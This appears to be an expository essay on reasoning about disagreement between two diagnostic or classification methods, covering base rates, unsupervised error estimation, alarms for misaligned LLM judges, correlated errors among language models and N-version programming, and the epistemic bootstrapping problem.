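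Odds make the calculation quicker. A is right 49 times for every error, and B is right 9 times. Dividing 49 by 9 gives odds of about 5.4 to 1 that A is right when they disagree, which is 84.5% again. The next table keeps A's accuracy at 98% and varies B's.

| B's reliability | Disagreements per 1,000 cases | A right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 98% |
| 70% | 308 | 95% |
| 80% | 212 | 92% |
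| 90% | 116 | 84.5% |
| 95% | 68 | 72% |
| 98% | 39 | 50% |
| 99% | 30 | 33% |

In the first row, B is no better than a coin flip, so its disagreement doesn't change the probability that A is right. When the two methods are equally reliable, that probability is always 50%, however good they are. Two methods that are each right 999 times in 1,000 will disagree in about two of every 1,000 cases, and then their records give no reason to prefer either one.

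### When there are more than two answers

If a question has many possible answers, both methods can be wrong and still disagree. In the restaurant example from the last section, the right share might be neither $43 nor $45.

Suppose two language models each give the year of some treaty. One is right 70% of the time, the other 60%, and their errors are independent. In 100 questions, on average, only the better model is right on 28, only the worse one on 18, and neither on 12. When both are wrong, they will usually give different years. If they always do, they disagree on 58 questions. The better model is right on 48% of these, the worse one on 31%, and neither on 21%, so the better model's answer is the most likely to be right but is still wrong more often than not. On yes/no questions, the models would agree whenever both were wrong, leaving 46 disagreements, and the better model would be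 right in 61% of them.

If there are *k* possible answers and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other *k* − 1, the formula's denominator gains the term (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(*k* − 2)/(*k* − 1). This term makes little difference for methods as good as A and B, because they are rarely both wrong. Even with unlimited possible answers, A's chance of being right only drops from 84.5% to 83%.

Agreement, however, becomes much better evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. On yes/no questions, the two language models would be right in 78% of the cases where they agree. If wrong guesses were spread evenly over 50 different years, that figure would be above 99%, since two models would rarely choose the same wrong year by chance. This doesn't apply to questions with one tempting wrong answer, like the 10 cents in the bat-and-ball puzzle.

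### Why the base rate matters

The 84.5% is an average over two kinds of disagreement, cases where A's answer is yes and B's is no, and cases where the answers are reversed. A's chance of being right can be very different in the two, and the doctor faces only the first kind.

The difference is largest when one answer is rare. Suppose a clinic screens 100,000 people, of whom 1% are ill, and each method errs equally often on the ill and the healthy. Method A finds 980 of the 1,000 ill people but also flags 2% of the 99,000 healthy ones, which is 1,980 false alarms.

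| Results | People | A right about | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes, before anyone runs B | 2,960 | 980 | 33% |
| A yes, B no | 1,880 | 98 | 5% |
| A no, B yes | 9,720 | 9,702 | 99.8% |
| All disagreements | 11,600 | 9,800 | 84.5% |

So a positive result from A is right only a third of the time, even though A is 98% reliable. If B is then negative, the chance that the person is ill falls to about 5%, and if B is also positive, it rises to 82%. A negative result from A is almost certainly right even when B contradicts it. Someone who applied the 84.5% to both kinds of disagreement would treat many healthy people.

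The same thing happens in real data. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, had three language models grade another model's answers to multi-step arithmetic problems as correct or incorrect. Of the 281 answers, 237 were incorrect. GPT-4 Turbo's grades were right 83% of the time and Claude Haiku's 60%. The formula gives GPT-4 Turbo a 76% chance of being right when the two disagree, and it was right in 88 of 114 disagreements, or 77%. But its accuracy depended on which grade it gave. GPT-4 Turbo was right in 86 of the 101 disagreements where it marked the answer incorrect, but in only 2 of the 13 where it marked the answer correct. The formula's 76% is close to the overall rate, but it would badly mislead anyone who relied on it when GPT-4 Turbo had marked an answer correct.

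The doctor's own hospital is less extreme. In the split used earlier, 10% of patients were ill, and A missed 11% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the healthy. If B is wrong about 10% of each group, then in every 10,000 patients there are 170 whom A flags and B does not, and 89 of them are ill. The doctor should therefore be about 52% confident in A when only A flags a patient. This is far below the average of 84.5% across all disagreements, which here comes mostly from the 990 patients whom only B flags.

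The split of B's errors between misses and false alarms also matters. Suppose B is still wrong about 1,000 patients in 10,000, but 900 of the errors are misses and only 100 are false alarms. B now misses 90% of the ill. Of the 890 patients with a yes from A and a no from B, 801 (90%) are ill. With the same two error totals, the probability that the patient is ill can range from about 50% to near certainty, so the doctor should first ask the laboratory for B's sensitivity and specificity.

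In this second version, the average over all disagreements is also 90%, up from 84.5%. The formula fails because both methods now err much more often on ill patients than on healthy ones. Their errors are therefore concentrated in the same group, even though they are still independent within each group. The formula is exact only if at least one method errs equally often on ill and healthy patients.

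### What a disagreement teaches about A

So far A's reliability has been a fixed number, and the disagreement has only changed the odds for one patient. But the doctor may be unsure whether the 98% holds for patients who, like this one, had a portable scan, and then B's result is also evidence about how reliable A is for them.

Say she thinks there is a 10% chance that A is only 70% reliable on such cases, and a 90% chance that it is 98% reliable as usual. For simplicity, she trusts B's 90% and uses the average formula. The methods will disagree on 11.6% of cases if A is 98% reliable, and on 34% if A is only 70% reliable. The 34% is made up of 7% where A is right and B is wrong, and 27% where B is right and A is wrong. A disagreement is therefore about three times as likely if her worry is correct.

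In 1,000 situations like hers, the worry would be correct in 100, and A and the independent method would disagree in 34 of those. It would be mistaken in 900, with about 104 disagreements. So one disagreement raises the probability that A is unreliable here from 10% to 34/138, or about 25%. Her confidence in A's answer for this patient falls from 95% to 69%, a larger drop than it would have been without the worry.

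If A and B disagree on five of ten such cases, the probability that A is unreliable rises to about 85%. She should then switch from A to B, because A would have only a 24% chance of being right in the next disagreement, even though its overall record is five times as good. If the methods disagree on only one of the ten cases, which is about what their records lead her to expect, the probability that A is unreliable falls to about 2%.

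The starting probability matters a good deal. Someone who initially gave the worry a 1% probability would raise it to 34% after five disagreements in ten cases, and would still think A was probably fine. The ten cases must also come from different patients.

A more serious weakness is that the doctor took B's reliability for granted. If A is 98% reliable and B is right on only two thirds of these cases, the methods will also disagree 34% of the time. Suppose she gives each of these two explanations a 10% probability. After five disagreements in ten, each is about 46% likely, and just counting more disagreements won't separate them. This was the difficulty with the bedridden patients who might be too weak to cough up a good sample. To find out which method has gone wrong, somebody has to establish the truth about some of the patients or bring in a third method.

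### What disagreement can refute without an answer key

Two methods by themselves can still show that something is wrong. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from an equation that holds for any two yes/no classifiers, whether or not their errors are independent. Written for disagreements, it is:

disagreement rate = A's error rate + B's error rate − 2 × the rate at which both are wrong

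If A is wrong on 2% of cases and B on 10%, they disagree on between 8% and 12% of cases. The rate is 8% if B fails on every case that A fails on, and 12% if they never fail together.

Suppose A's maker claims an error rate of at most 2%, B's maker claims at most 10%, and a hospital finds that A and B disagree on 250 of 1,000 patients. Even without knowing which patients are ill, the hospital can tell that the two error rates on the 1,000 patients add up to at least 25%, so at least one maker's claim is false for them. If B's maker is right, A is wrong at least 15% of the time, and if A's maker is right, B is wrong at least 23% of the time.

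The equation is exact for the patients the hospital examined, but the makers' claims are presumably about patients in general, so luck could explain a small excess of disagreements. If two methods disagree on 12% of cases in the long run, there is about an 8% chance that they will disagree on at least 5 of 20 cases. Luck is not a plausible explanation for 250 disagreements in 1,000 cases.

If the methods agree on all 1,000 patients, that refutes neither claim. They may both be right about every patient or both be wrong about every patient, since even two copies of the same faulty program would agree every time.

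### Corrada-Emmanuel's alarm

Andrés Corrada-Emmanuel has built a general theory on this asymmetry between agreement and disagreement. He calls it a logic of unsupervised evaluation, where "unsupervised" means that nobody has an answer key. The theory works out which combinations of scores are possible given the answers a set of classifiers gave, but it doesn't estimate how good the classifiers are.

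A program sorts ten items, answering yes to four and no to six. A full evaluation consists of three numbers: how many items are truly yes, how many of those the program got right, and how many of the true noes it got right. Before anyone sees its answers, 286 evaluations are possible. Afterwards only 35 remain, because zero to four of its yeses can be right and zero to six of its noes, which gives 5 × 7 combinations.

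To turn this into an alarm, a user sets a requirement, for example that every classifier must be right on more than half of the true yeses and more than half of the true noes. For each possible number of true yeses, a computer checks whether all the classifiers could meet the requirement, given how often each answered yes. If no number would let them all meet it, at least one classifier has failed the requirement, and the alarm goes off.

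The 2024 paper applies this to the three models that graded arithmetic answers. Of the 281 answers, Mistral Large marked only 27 as incorrect, while GPT-4 Turbo marked 234. Mistral Large can have caught more than half of the incorrect answers only if there were at most 53 of them. GPT-4 Turbo marked only 47 answers as correct, so it can have recognised more than half of the correct answers only if there were at most 93 of them, and therefore at least 188 incorrect ones. Both conditions can't be true, so at least one of the two graders fell short of the more-than-half standard.

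The answer key showed that Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo had both failed the requirement. Mistral Large caught 26 of the 237 incorrect answers, and GPT-4 Turbo recognised 21 of the 44 correct ones. Only Claude Haiku met the requirement, although it made more than twice as many errors as GPT-4 Turbo. When Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues paired Haiku with either of the other two, the alarm did not go off, even though each pair contained a grader that had failed. The absence of an alarm is therefore at best very weak evidence that the graders are good.

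Two later papers apply the idea to language models used as judges, which grade the output of other models. Developers use these judges because checking everything by hand is slow and expensive, but someone then has to check the judge, and that checker may need checking too. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, proposes the alarm as a partial way out of this regress because it requires only counting. He claims it has no false positives.

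His demonstration uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a test in which a judge reads two chatbots' answers and decides whether the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. GPT-4 preferred the first answer 4 times and the second 18 times, and called 3 ties. A panel of the test's creators preferred the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. According to the paper, these counts prove that at least one of the two graders was right on fewer than half of the cases of at least one type. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) repeats the example in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* and says the alarm would go off for any required accuracy above 46%.

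This is a mistake. Suppose the right answers were as follows:

| Right answer | Comparisons | Panel right on | GPT-4 right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First is better | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Second is better | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Tie | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Both graders would then be right on at least two thirds of every type. These numbers fit each grader's totals and the published counts of how the two graders' verdicts matched up on individual comparisons, so an alarm set at 50% should not have gone off. The error is in the example and doesn't affect the underlying logic, which works as described for the three arithmetic graders. But the promise of no false positives holds only if the calculation is done correctly, and with three possible verdicts it is evidently easy to get wrong.

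Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that even when the alarm works, it can't identify which judge failed or detect a mistake that all the judges share. It also assumes that the test has right answers, which is debatable when human experts comparing chatbots agree with each other only about 80% of the time. The user has to decide what accuracy to demand, and the logic doesn't help with that.

The simplest version of the alarm also misses some obvious failures because it uses only each judge's totals. Two judges might each choose the first chatbot ten times and call a tie ten times, but never agree on a single comparison. The simple alarm can't detect this because their totals are identical. A more detailed version, which compares the judges' verdicts question by question, can detect it.

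### Estimating error rates from agreement alone

Statisticians had already been working for decades on how to measure errors, not just detect them, without an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates of several observers, such as doctors filling in a patient's record, when nobody knows the true entries. The procedure starts with a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority opinion. It measures each observer against that guess, makes a new guess that gives more weight to the observers who did well, and repeats these steps until the estimates barely change.

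The method assumes that the observers' errors are independent given the truth, which lets it estimate their accuracy from how often they agree. If three observers have no tendency to make the same mistakes, two who often agree are probably both often right.

Platanios and colleagues show that when three yes/no methods make independent errors over all cases, their exact error rates can be calculated by hand from how often each pair agrees, without checking whether any answer was right. Suppose the running example also has a method C that is right 80% of the time. A and B then agree on 88.4% of cases, A and C on 78.8%, and B and C on 74%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.768, 0.576 and 0.48. Multiplying the two numbers that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.9216. The square root of that, 0.96, is 1 minus twice A's error rate, so A is wrong on 2% of cases.

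The negative square root fits the agreements equally well, and it makes A wrong on 98% of cases. Every method of this kind has a mirror-image solution that gives the same agreements but swaps the true yeses and noes, so accurate classifiers become inaccurate and vice versa. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies Dawid and Skene's model to panels of language-model judges, chooses the solution that agrees with the majority vote. This is reasonable if most of the judges are better than chance, but the data can't show that they are.

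Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, estimated error rates with only two tests by using two populations with different rates of disease. To see why this helps, suppose almost nobody is ill in one population and almost everybody is ill in the other. Then almost every positive in the first is a false alarm, and almost every negative in the second is a miss. Hui and Walter showed that the populations don't have to be this extreme, as long as their rates of disease differ. There are six unknowns: a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate for each test, and the share of ill people in each population. Each population supplies three independent counts, which is just enough to estimate all six.

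Hui and Walter tried their calculation on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, with results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. It put the disease rate at 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% at the sanatorium, and estimated that Mantoux missed 3.4% of ill people and Tine 3.1%. Other researchers had given both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, and had found miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3%. The match is impressive, especially since two skin tests are not obviously independent. Hui and Walter's example of tests with unrelated bases was an X-ray and a blood test, which is close to the doctor's A and B.

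Evans (2022) applied this approach to classifiers in *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*, so a hospital could in principle use it on A and B with patients from two wards, though it would need many patients. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* simulated trials of a tuberculosis test for cattle and found that measuring a sensitivity of 70% to within about 5 percentage points would take about 50,000 samples without a perfect reference test, compared with about 320 from animals already known to be infected.

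Hui and Walter also had to assume that each test has the same error rates in both populations. That assumption is doubtful for A if one ward uses the portable scanner, and it may be doubtful for language models too. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on what it evaluates, so rates measured on one AI agent's work may not hold for another's.

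Independence is usually the weakest assumption. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied ten language-model judges and found that, because they shared errors, they were worth only about 3.5 independent ones. Sometimes the calculation itself shows that the assumption is false. If we put the agreement rates of the three arithmetic graders into the three-method formula, we get an error rate of minus 12% for GPT-4 Turbo. That is impossible, so the graders' errors can't have been independent over all 281 answers. One reason is that the graders did much better on one kind of answer than on the other.

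Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues criticise the three-method formula for overlooking this, and they offer another exact solution that requires independence only within each kind of case. Their solution can also reveal that errors are not independent, by producing numbers that no real test could have produced. But an earlier paper, *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023), acknowledges that such checks miss some dependent errors, so a plausible result doesn't prove that the errors were independent.

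A hospital that knows nothing about how A's and B's errors are related can use the alarm, or the simple bound on disagreements, and trust it when it goes off. If the hospital has good reason to think the errors are independent, it can estimate the error rates. In both cases it still needs some answers from outside. Even the exact solution for three independent classifiers has a mirror image that someone has to rule out. If the solution shows that one classifier is either always right or always wrong, checking a single case is enough to tell which.

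## What makes a second method independent

Most of the calculations so far assumed that A and B err independently given the truth. This means that once someone knows whether a patient is ill, learning that A was wrong doesn't change the chance that B was wrong.

Separate developers and different algorithms don't guarantee that two methods' errors are independent. Two companies that have had no contact can build classifiers that both mistake old scars for disease, and two different algorithms can learn the same mistake from the same scans. Frequent disagreement doesn't guarantee it either, since a program that printed the opposite of A's answer would disagree with A about every patient but add no information to A's answer. Methods with independent errors may agree most of the time, as A and B did on 884 of 1,000 patients, because both are usually right.

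### How methods come to share errors

Two methods can fail on the same cases for several reasons:

- They learned from the same data. If a public collection of scans contains few people with healed tuberculosis, every program trained on it may take scars for active disease. AI weather models trained on the same reanalysis tended to miss the same records.
- They learned from the same labels. If the radiologists who labelled the scans overlooked faint lesions, programs trained on those labels will learn to overlook them too.
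- They receive the same input. Two programs that read one blurred scan may both fail because of the blur. B uses sputum, so a blurred scan can't affect it.
- One of them learned from the other's outputs. Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one, and the small model then picks up the larger one's mistakes.
- Some cases are hard for every method. Early disease can leave only faint marks on the lungs and few bacteria in the sputum.

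Hard cases can produce shared errors even if two methods have nothing else in common. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients are hard to diagnose. A is wrong about 15 of them and 5 of the other 900, and B is wrong about 60 of them and 40 of the other 900. If their errors are independent within each group, B will be wrong about roughly 9 of the 15 hard patients A got wrong. If their errors were independent across all 1,000 patients, they would share only about 2. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee proved a general version of this result for software in 1985.

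### The running example with 15 shared errors

Now suppose A and B are both wrong about the same 15 patients. Their total errors are still 20 and 100, so A alone is wrong about 5 patients and B alone about 85. The table compares this with other amounts of overlap.

| Shared errors | Disagreements | A right when they disagree | Both wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 (83.3%) | 0 of 880 (0%) |
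| 2 | 116 | 98 (84.5%) | 2 of 884 (0.2%) |
| 10 | 100 | 90 (90%) | 10 of 900 (1.1%) |
| 15 | 90 | 85 (94.4%) | 15 of 910 (1.6%) |
| 20 | 80 | 80 (100%) | 20 of 920 (2.2%) |

With 15 shared errors, agreement is much less reassuring, because it lowers the doctor's risk of error only from 2% with A's answer alone to 1.6%. B is also a poor way to find A's mistakes, since it disagrees with A on only 5 of the 20. In the last row, B fails wherever A does, and an answer they agree on is slightly more likely to be wrong than A's answer alone.

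A is right in a higher proportion of the disagreements when the methods share more errors. The methods agree on a patient they both get wrong, so each extra shared error removes one of A's errors and one of B's from the disagreements. Increasing the shared errors from 2 to 15 cuts the disagreements in which A is wrong from 18 to 5, and those in which B is wrong from 98 to 85. This favours A because A made fewer errors to begin with.

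### Programs that people wrote separately

Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried to make software safer by having several teams write the same program. In N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions and accepts the output most of them give. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail on only about three inputs in a million. Some engineers also proposed testing two versions against each other and assuming both were right whenever their outputs matched.

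In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

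Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 inputs on which at least two programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently because joint failures were too common.

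Working at different universities didn't prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 71 inputs, and two California programs also failed on all 71. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The students named surprisingly similar parts of the task as the hardest. Knight and Leveson doubted that unclear instructions caused the failures, since they had already corrected the requirements after an earlier experiment. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but not that it is useless.

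Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. The models, all from early 2026, included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they wrote programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, and in 81 of them the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

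Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a vote among three failed 131 times. Part of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173. But voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models may not give independent answers even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large sets of multiple-choice results, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%. The newest models the paper names, such as Llama 3.3 and an October 2024 version of Claude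 Sonnet, are now about two years old.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

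Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They compared only models from different developers so that imitation within a company couldn't explain the trend. They also had nine models released in 2024, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and 3.3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, judge whether other models' answers were correct without seeing an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own.

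For example, the largest Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Less accurate models also tend to be less similar to a good judge, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. All nine judges still gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. This correlation doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher scores, but it plausibly could, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as right.

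### What happens when models vote

If models make the same mistakes, a vote among them should be less reliable than it looks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, ranging from Command R of August 2024 to the 2026 releases GPT-5.4, GLM 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

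The 15 models were right about 75% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right on about 98% of the questions. The actual result is therefore good evidence of shared errors, even though a vote can lose to the best model simply because weak models count as much as strong ones. Manrique and colleagues also report that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some of the hardest questions referred to a document that none of the models had received, so the shared errors on those questions came from the input.

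In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 questions, and 90.9% of those answers were right. Unanimous answers from independent judges with the same error rates would have been right 99.99% of the time.

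Kohli estimates that the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The formula is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. The 2.2 figure describes how much information the judges add when someone averages their error rates, so it doesn't mean two judges could replace the panel.

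Hard questions don't seem to be the main reason for the shortfall. When Kohli grouped questions by how much people disagreed about them, difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel and an independent one on any of the three datasets. But questions easy for people may still be hard for language models. Kohli also counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, but when people are divided, a panel that sides with the minority isn't clearly wrong.

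Newer models share even more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues, whose ten weaker judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, also tested three models current in summer 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These models chose the better of two answers 91 to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56 and coincided 7.7 times as often as independent errors would. In the running example, that would mean about 15 shared errors instead of 2. Errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company.

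Some of that correlation could come from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 4% of the labels on yes/no questions are wrong, and two models each make real errors on another 4%, independently of each other. Both models will usually be marked wrong where the key is wrong, which alone creates a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues deliberately corrupted up to 10% of the labels, and the correlation among the ten weaker judges hardly changed. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the questions, so a few bad labels mattered less for them than they would for models that are nearly always right.

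Strong and weak models shared few errors (correlation 0.07). Adding five weaker judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number of independent judges and raised the vote's accuracy from 90% to 91.5%. But the three newest models reached 93.3% voting on their own, so a second method can be independent and still too inaccurate to improve the result.

### A correlation of 0.77 between forecasts

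In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, and a version of Claude Sonnet to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three act almost like a single forecaster.

This figure can't support that conclusion by itself, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The same outcome therefore enters every model's error. Suppose two forecasters give on average 70% to events that happen and 30% to events that don't, and their estimates vary independently around these averages with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Among events with the same outcome, their errors are independent. But if half of the events happen, their errors across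 all events have a correlation of about 0.69. Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't would remove this effect.

There are other signs of a common bias. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Their errors also followed a pattern across topics that human forecasters had shown before ChatGPT appeared, so the models may have learned it from human writing. That comparison covers only five topics, though.

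### The variety-of-evidence thesis

Many philosophers of science accept the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than the same amount of similar evidence. The thesis fits the examples so far, but Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that it has exceptions.

In one model, an instrument is either reliable, and always gives the right answer, or worthless, and gives positive results at random at a fixed rate, and nobody knows which. Someone who wants two results can use one instrument twice or two instruments once each. Using two reduces the risk of relying entirely on a worthless one. But if worthless instruments rarely give positive results, a second positive from the same instrument is good evidence that it works, and this can outweigh the benefit of using two.

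Suppose the hypothesis starts at 50%:

| Chance that an instrument is reliable | How often a worthless one gives a positive | After two positives from one instrument | After one positive from each of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 88% | 84% |
| 80% | 50% | 94% | 99% |

Repeating a test with the same instrument is better when (1 − *r*)(1 − 2*a*) > *r*, where *r* is the chance that the instrument is reliable and *a* is how often a worthless one gives a positive. This requires the instrument to be more likely worthless than reliable, which isn't how the doctor sees A. The exception also depends on worthless instruments giving random answers. If she runs A again on the same scan, it will normally give the same answer whether that answer is right or wrong, so she needs a method that could fail differently to learn anything new.

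### Schupbach's test

Jonah Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) gives a more practical way to choose that method. On his account, a new method adds something if it can separate the hypothesis from a rival explanation that the earlier results left open. Brownian motion is an example. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen grains jiggling in water. They might have been alive, and looking at more pollen would not have ruled that out. Brown then saw the same motion in particles of glass and rock.

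The doctor can ask what besides disease could have caused A's yes. The patient may have an old scar, the portable machine may have blurred the scan, or a nurse may have attached the wrong name to it. For each possibility, she should ask whether the second method would have disagreed with A in that case. Suppose 6 of A's 9 false alarms were scars. Another image classifier that mistakes the same scars for disease would agree with A on all 6. If B wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, scarred or not, it would agree with A on fewer than one of the 6 on average. But if the nurse also put the wrong name on the sputum sample, B can't reveal the mix-up.

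On this view, whether two methods are independent depends on which mistake someone wants to rule out. A second image classifier from another company would be a reasonable check for bugs in A's software, but a poor check for errors involving scars.

A can also be right for a bad reason. Perhaps it treats signs that a scan came from the portable machine as signs of disease, because the sickest patients are often too weak to leave their beds. If this patient really is ill, an accurate second method will agree with A, and the doctor will have no hint that A used the wrong clue. To discover the problem, someone has to find cases where only one of the two is present, such as healthy people scanned with the portable machine.

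Schupbach's test covers only explanations that someone has thought of. Knight and Leveson's students could hardly have planned for a mistake about cosines that none of them knew they were making. But counting shared errors can reveal an overlap before anyone knows its cause.

### Measuring the overlap

To count shared errors, a hospital needs patients whose condition a third source has established, ideally one that doesn't share A's or B's weaknesses. It runs both methods on all these patients and counts how often both were right, only A was wrong, only B was wrong, and both were wrong. It should count ill and healthy patients separately, because independence has to hold within each group.

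The simplest comparison is between how often B fails when A fails and how often B fails when A is right. In the example with 15 shared errors, these rates are 15 in 20 (75%) and 85 in 980 (8.7%). If the errors were independent, both rates would be about 10%. Researchers often report one of these figures instead:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors compared with the number expected | 15 / 2 | 7.5 |
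| Correlation of errors | (0.015 − 0.002) / √(0.02 × 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.90) | 0.31 |
| Error consistency | (0.910 − 0.884) / (1 − 0.884) | 0.22 |

Error consistency starts from the share of cases on which both methods are right or both are wrong, here 91.0%. It subtracts the 88.4% expected if errors were independent, then divides by the largest value that difference could have. When there are more than two possible answers, it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues therefore developed a version that counts them as disagreement and uses the models' probabilities where available.

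In this example, B misses three quarters of A's errors even though the correlation is only 0.31. The correlation couldn't be higher than 0.43 even if B missed all of them, because B also makes many errors that A doesn't. The hospital should therefore look at the four counts as well.

The result's precision depends mostly on how many errors A made. If B missed 15 of A's 20 errors, the true share it misses could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted examples to choose between voting rules, and their weaker judges made dozens of errors in a sample that size. A would make about two, far too few to measure an overlap. The hospital also can't save work by checking only the disagreements, because all the shared errors are in cases where the methods agree. If 15 of 910 agreed answers are wrong, it would have to check about 165 at random for a 95% chance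 of finding at least one.

An average over many methods can also be misleading. When Hossain and colleagues simulated a weakness that affected only some of their judges, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, even though the majority's verdicts became less reliable. The cases on which several methods failed together may have something in common that the average doesn't show, such as the type of scanner or the group of patients.

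Measuring independence is impractical when the methods are extremely reliable. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish it for software that must almost never fail. By the rule of three, showing that two methods fail together less than once in a million cases would take about three million cases with no shared failures, and someone would have to know the right answer to every one.

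## Why a system cannot certify its own reliability

Checking A's answers independently takes time and money, so people may be tempted to treat the answers themselves as evidence that A is right. In *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000), the philosopher Jonathan Vogel describes a driver, Roxanne, who does this with her car's gas gauge.

*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) describes Roxanne, whose fuel gauge is reliable, though she has no reason to think that it is or isn't. She can't see into the tank and doesn't remember when she last filled it. One morning the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She also knows what the gauge reads, so she concludes that the gauge was right. She does the same the next day, when it reads a quarter, and continues for ten days. She has judged the gauge right every time, so she concludes that it is reliable.

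Most philosophers who discuss the case agree that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge, since she never put a dipstick in the tank. Vogel called her procedure bootstrapping and used it as an objection to reliabilism. Barnett lays out the argument in steps:

1. Roxanne is justified in believing that the tank is full on day one.
2. If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge was right on day one.
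3. If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge made no errors in ten days.
4. If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge is reliable.
5. Therefore, she is justified in believing that the gauge is reliable.

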